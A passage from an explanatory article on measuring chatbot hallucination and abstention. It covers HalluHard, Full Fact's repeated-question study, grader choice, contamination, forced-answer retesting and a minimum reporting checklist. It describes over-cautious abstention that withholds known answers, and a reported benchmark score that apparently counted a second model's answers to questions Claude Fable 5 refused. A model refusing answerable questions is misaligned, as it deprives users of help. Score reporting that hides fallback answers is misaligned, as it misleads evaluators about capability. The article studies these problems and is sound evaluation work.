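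A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge instead checks the whole reply for invented packages, imports or functions. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated replies for programming.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
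| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus's average, but did not help it with programming or help GPT-5.2 with legal questions. Search prevented invented sources much more effectively than unsupported details. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28 to 6 percent, but the share that the source did not support fell only from 74 to 52 percent.

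These results are best read as a measure of how far a user can trust the citations. They don't show that 84 percent of Opus's statements about research were false, because a true statement attached to the wrong paper also fails the test. Giving exact citations from memory is also very demanding, since a model can retain a finding without retaining its source.

Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first reply also reappeared later in the conversation. Outside programming, hallucination rates rose with each turn, which single-question tests cannot detect. More reasoning did not consistently lower the rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46 percent without reasoning, 29 percent at low effort, 34 percent at medium and 26 percent at high, while Opus stayed between 45 and 46 percent at all three effort levels.

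### Public chatbots and developers' own tests

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks to test what people see when they use them. Its staff marked the replies to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

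Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation around the most sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as UK-wide. In a few cases a chatbot's answers changed materially over time. With only 22 questions, the project can't give precise error rates, and it doesn't separate errors of memory from errors of search. But because it repeated its questions, it could catch answers that are right on some days and wrong on others, which a benchmark that asks each question once would miss.

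Developers report some closed-book results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI compared seven models with browsing turned off. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.8 to 9.6 percent on two sets of LongFact prompts, and from 3.7 to 37.7 percent on FActScore biographies, which involve more obscure people.

"Hallucination rate" here means the share of claims that are wrong. In HalluHard it means the share of claims that their cited sources don't support, and in AA-Omniscience it means the share of missed questions that got a wrong answer, so the three rates can't be compared directly.

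### How far to trust the scores

Grading errors matter most for cautious models, because they make up a larger share of recorded errors when a model makes fewer real mistakes. If 3 percent of the answers in a key are wrong and a model answers all of those questions correctly, the grader records 3 false errors per 100 questions. That would be 40 percent of Argon's 7.5 recorded errors, but only 16 percent of Astra's 18.9.

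The choice of grader can also shift results. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AA-Omniscience grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It made other changes to its Intelligence Index at the same time, and most models' index scores changed by less than a point. AA-Omniscience is only one part of the index, so scores on that test could have changed more. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two people on more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with them on 88 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.5 percent.

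Some replies are hard to classify. In one example from the AA-Omniscience instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. The rule is sensible, but it lets a model offer guesses without risking a penalty. Moon's difficulties with coding abstentions show that other graders may classify such replies differently.

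The same category includes policy refusals, so a model that refuses a question about a dangerous chemical appears to show good judgement about its own knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA's hardest science questions when another Claude model answered the ones Fable refused, and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2's leading result with "Default Fallback", which suggests that the score may also include answers from a second model.

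Contamination is another risk, because a model that saw a test's answers in training will look more knowledgeable and better calibrated than it is. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the two sets are about equally hard. Later models could still have trained on the public questions, and a growing gap between the sets would be a warning sign.

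Changing a benchmark's questions can alter a result as much as changing the model. Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on the first version and is 4 percent on version 1.1. Removing questions that Argon answered correctly could not have caused this drop, because the rate excludes correct answers. The drop must come from the repaired, removed or added questions, or from a change in the model or its settings. If the repairs explain much of it, some of the answers originally counted as hallucinations were marked wrong because of faults in the test.

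Selecting questions for difficulty introduces bias. A question that many strong models get wrong may be hard, but its listed answer may also be wrong. Such questions are more likely than ordinary ones to involve a shared misconception. Error rates on these tests therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users.

The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an invitation to decline, which users rarely give. A model that relies on this invitation may guess much more in ordinary use. The prompt also states a preference for abstaining but no penalty, so it is only partly an open rubric, and each model has to interpret how strong the preference is.

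### Asking again for a forced answer

A tester can find out what a model withheld by asking for its best guess on every declined question, as in *I-CALM*. A new conversation is better for this than a follow-up, because a model that has just declined may do so again for consistency. The prompt should state that only right answers earn credit.

Jackson and colleagues did not do this for AA-Omniscience, so it is unclear how much Argon knows. Suppose a tester forced it to answer the 42.5 questions per 100 that it declined. If it got 5 right, its abstentions would be well justified, because answering everything would lower its score at L = 1 from 42.5 to 10. If it got 25 right, it would be withholding many correct answers. Answering everything would then raise its score at L = 1 from 42.5 to 50 but lower its score at L = 3 from 27.5 to 0.

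The average can hide bad decisions, however. Two models might each get 30 percent of their declined questions right when forced to answer. If one has a 30 percent chance on every question, declining them all was the best policy at L = 1. If the other always gets the same 30 percent right and the rest wrong, 30 of every 100 questions it declined were ones it could reliably answer. The tester can tell these models apart by forcing several answers to each question. An abstention is over-cautious if the share of right answers to that question is clearly above the confidence threshold.

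As a control, the tester should also use the forced prompt on questions that the model answered the first time, because new wording can change an answer for reasons unrelated to abstention. The tester should also correct for lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. A model that still refuses may be following a policy, so the tester should count those cases separately.

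Requiring two models to answer every question also makes their knowledge comparable. If Argon then matched Astra's accuracy, caution would explain the difference between them, and an operator might recover the answers Argon withheld by changing the prompt. If Argon's accuracy stayed well below Astra's, no change to the abstention threshold would close the gap.

### A minimum report

An evaluator who publishes a closed-book result should include at least the following:

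1. **Five counts:** right, partially right, wrong, abstained and refused on policy grounds, with the total number of questions. Every other measure of accuracy or risk follows from these.
2. **Coverage and selective risk:** both together, with the formula for anything called a "hallucination rate".
3. **Scores at several penalties:** for example 0, 1, 3 and 9, beside the always-abstain score of 0, with a note on whether the model knew the penalty.
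4. **The full prompt:** including any permission to decline, and results for the same questions without that permission.
5. **Forced answers:** accuracy on the declined questions, from several attempts at each.
6. **Grading:** the grader's name and version, the rule for hedged replies, and the results of a human check that covers errors and abstentions as well as right answers.
7. **The test conditions:** the version of the question set, how much of it is public, the model's reasoning setting, confirmation that search was off, and whether a second model answered any questions.
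8. **Sampling error:** a margin for each score and for the difference between any two models that the report ranks.
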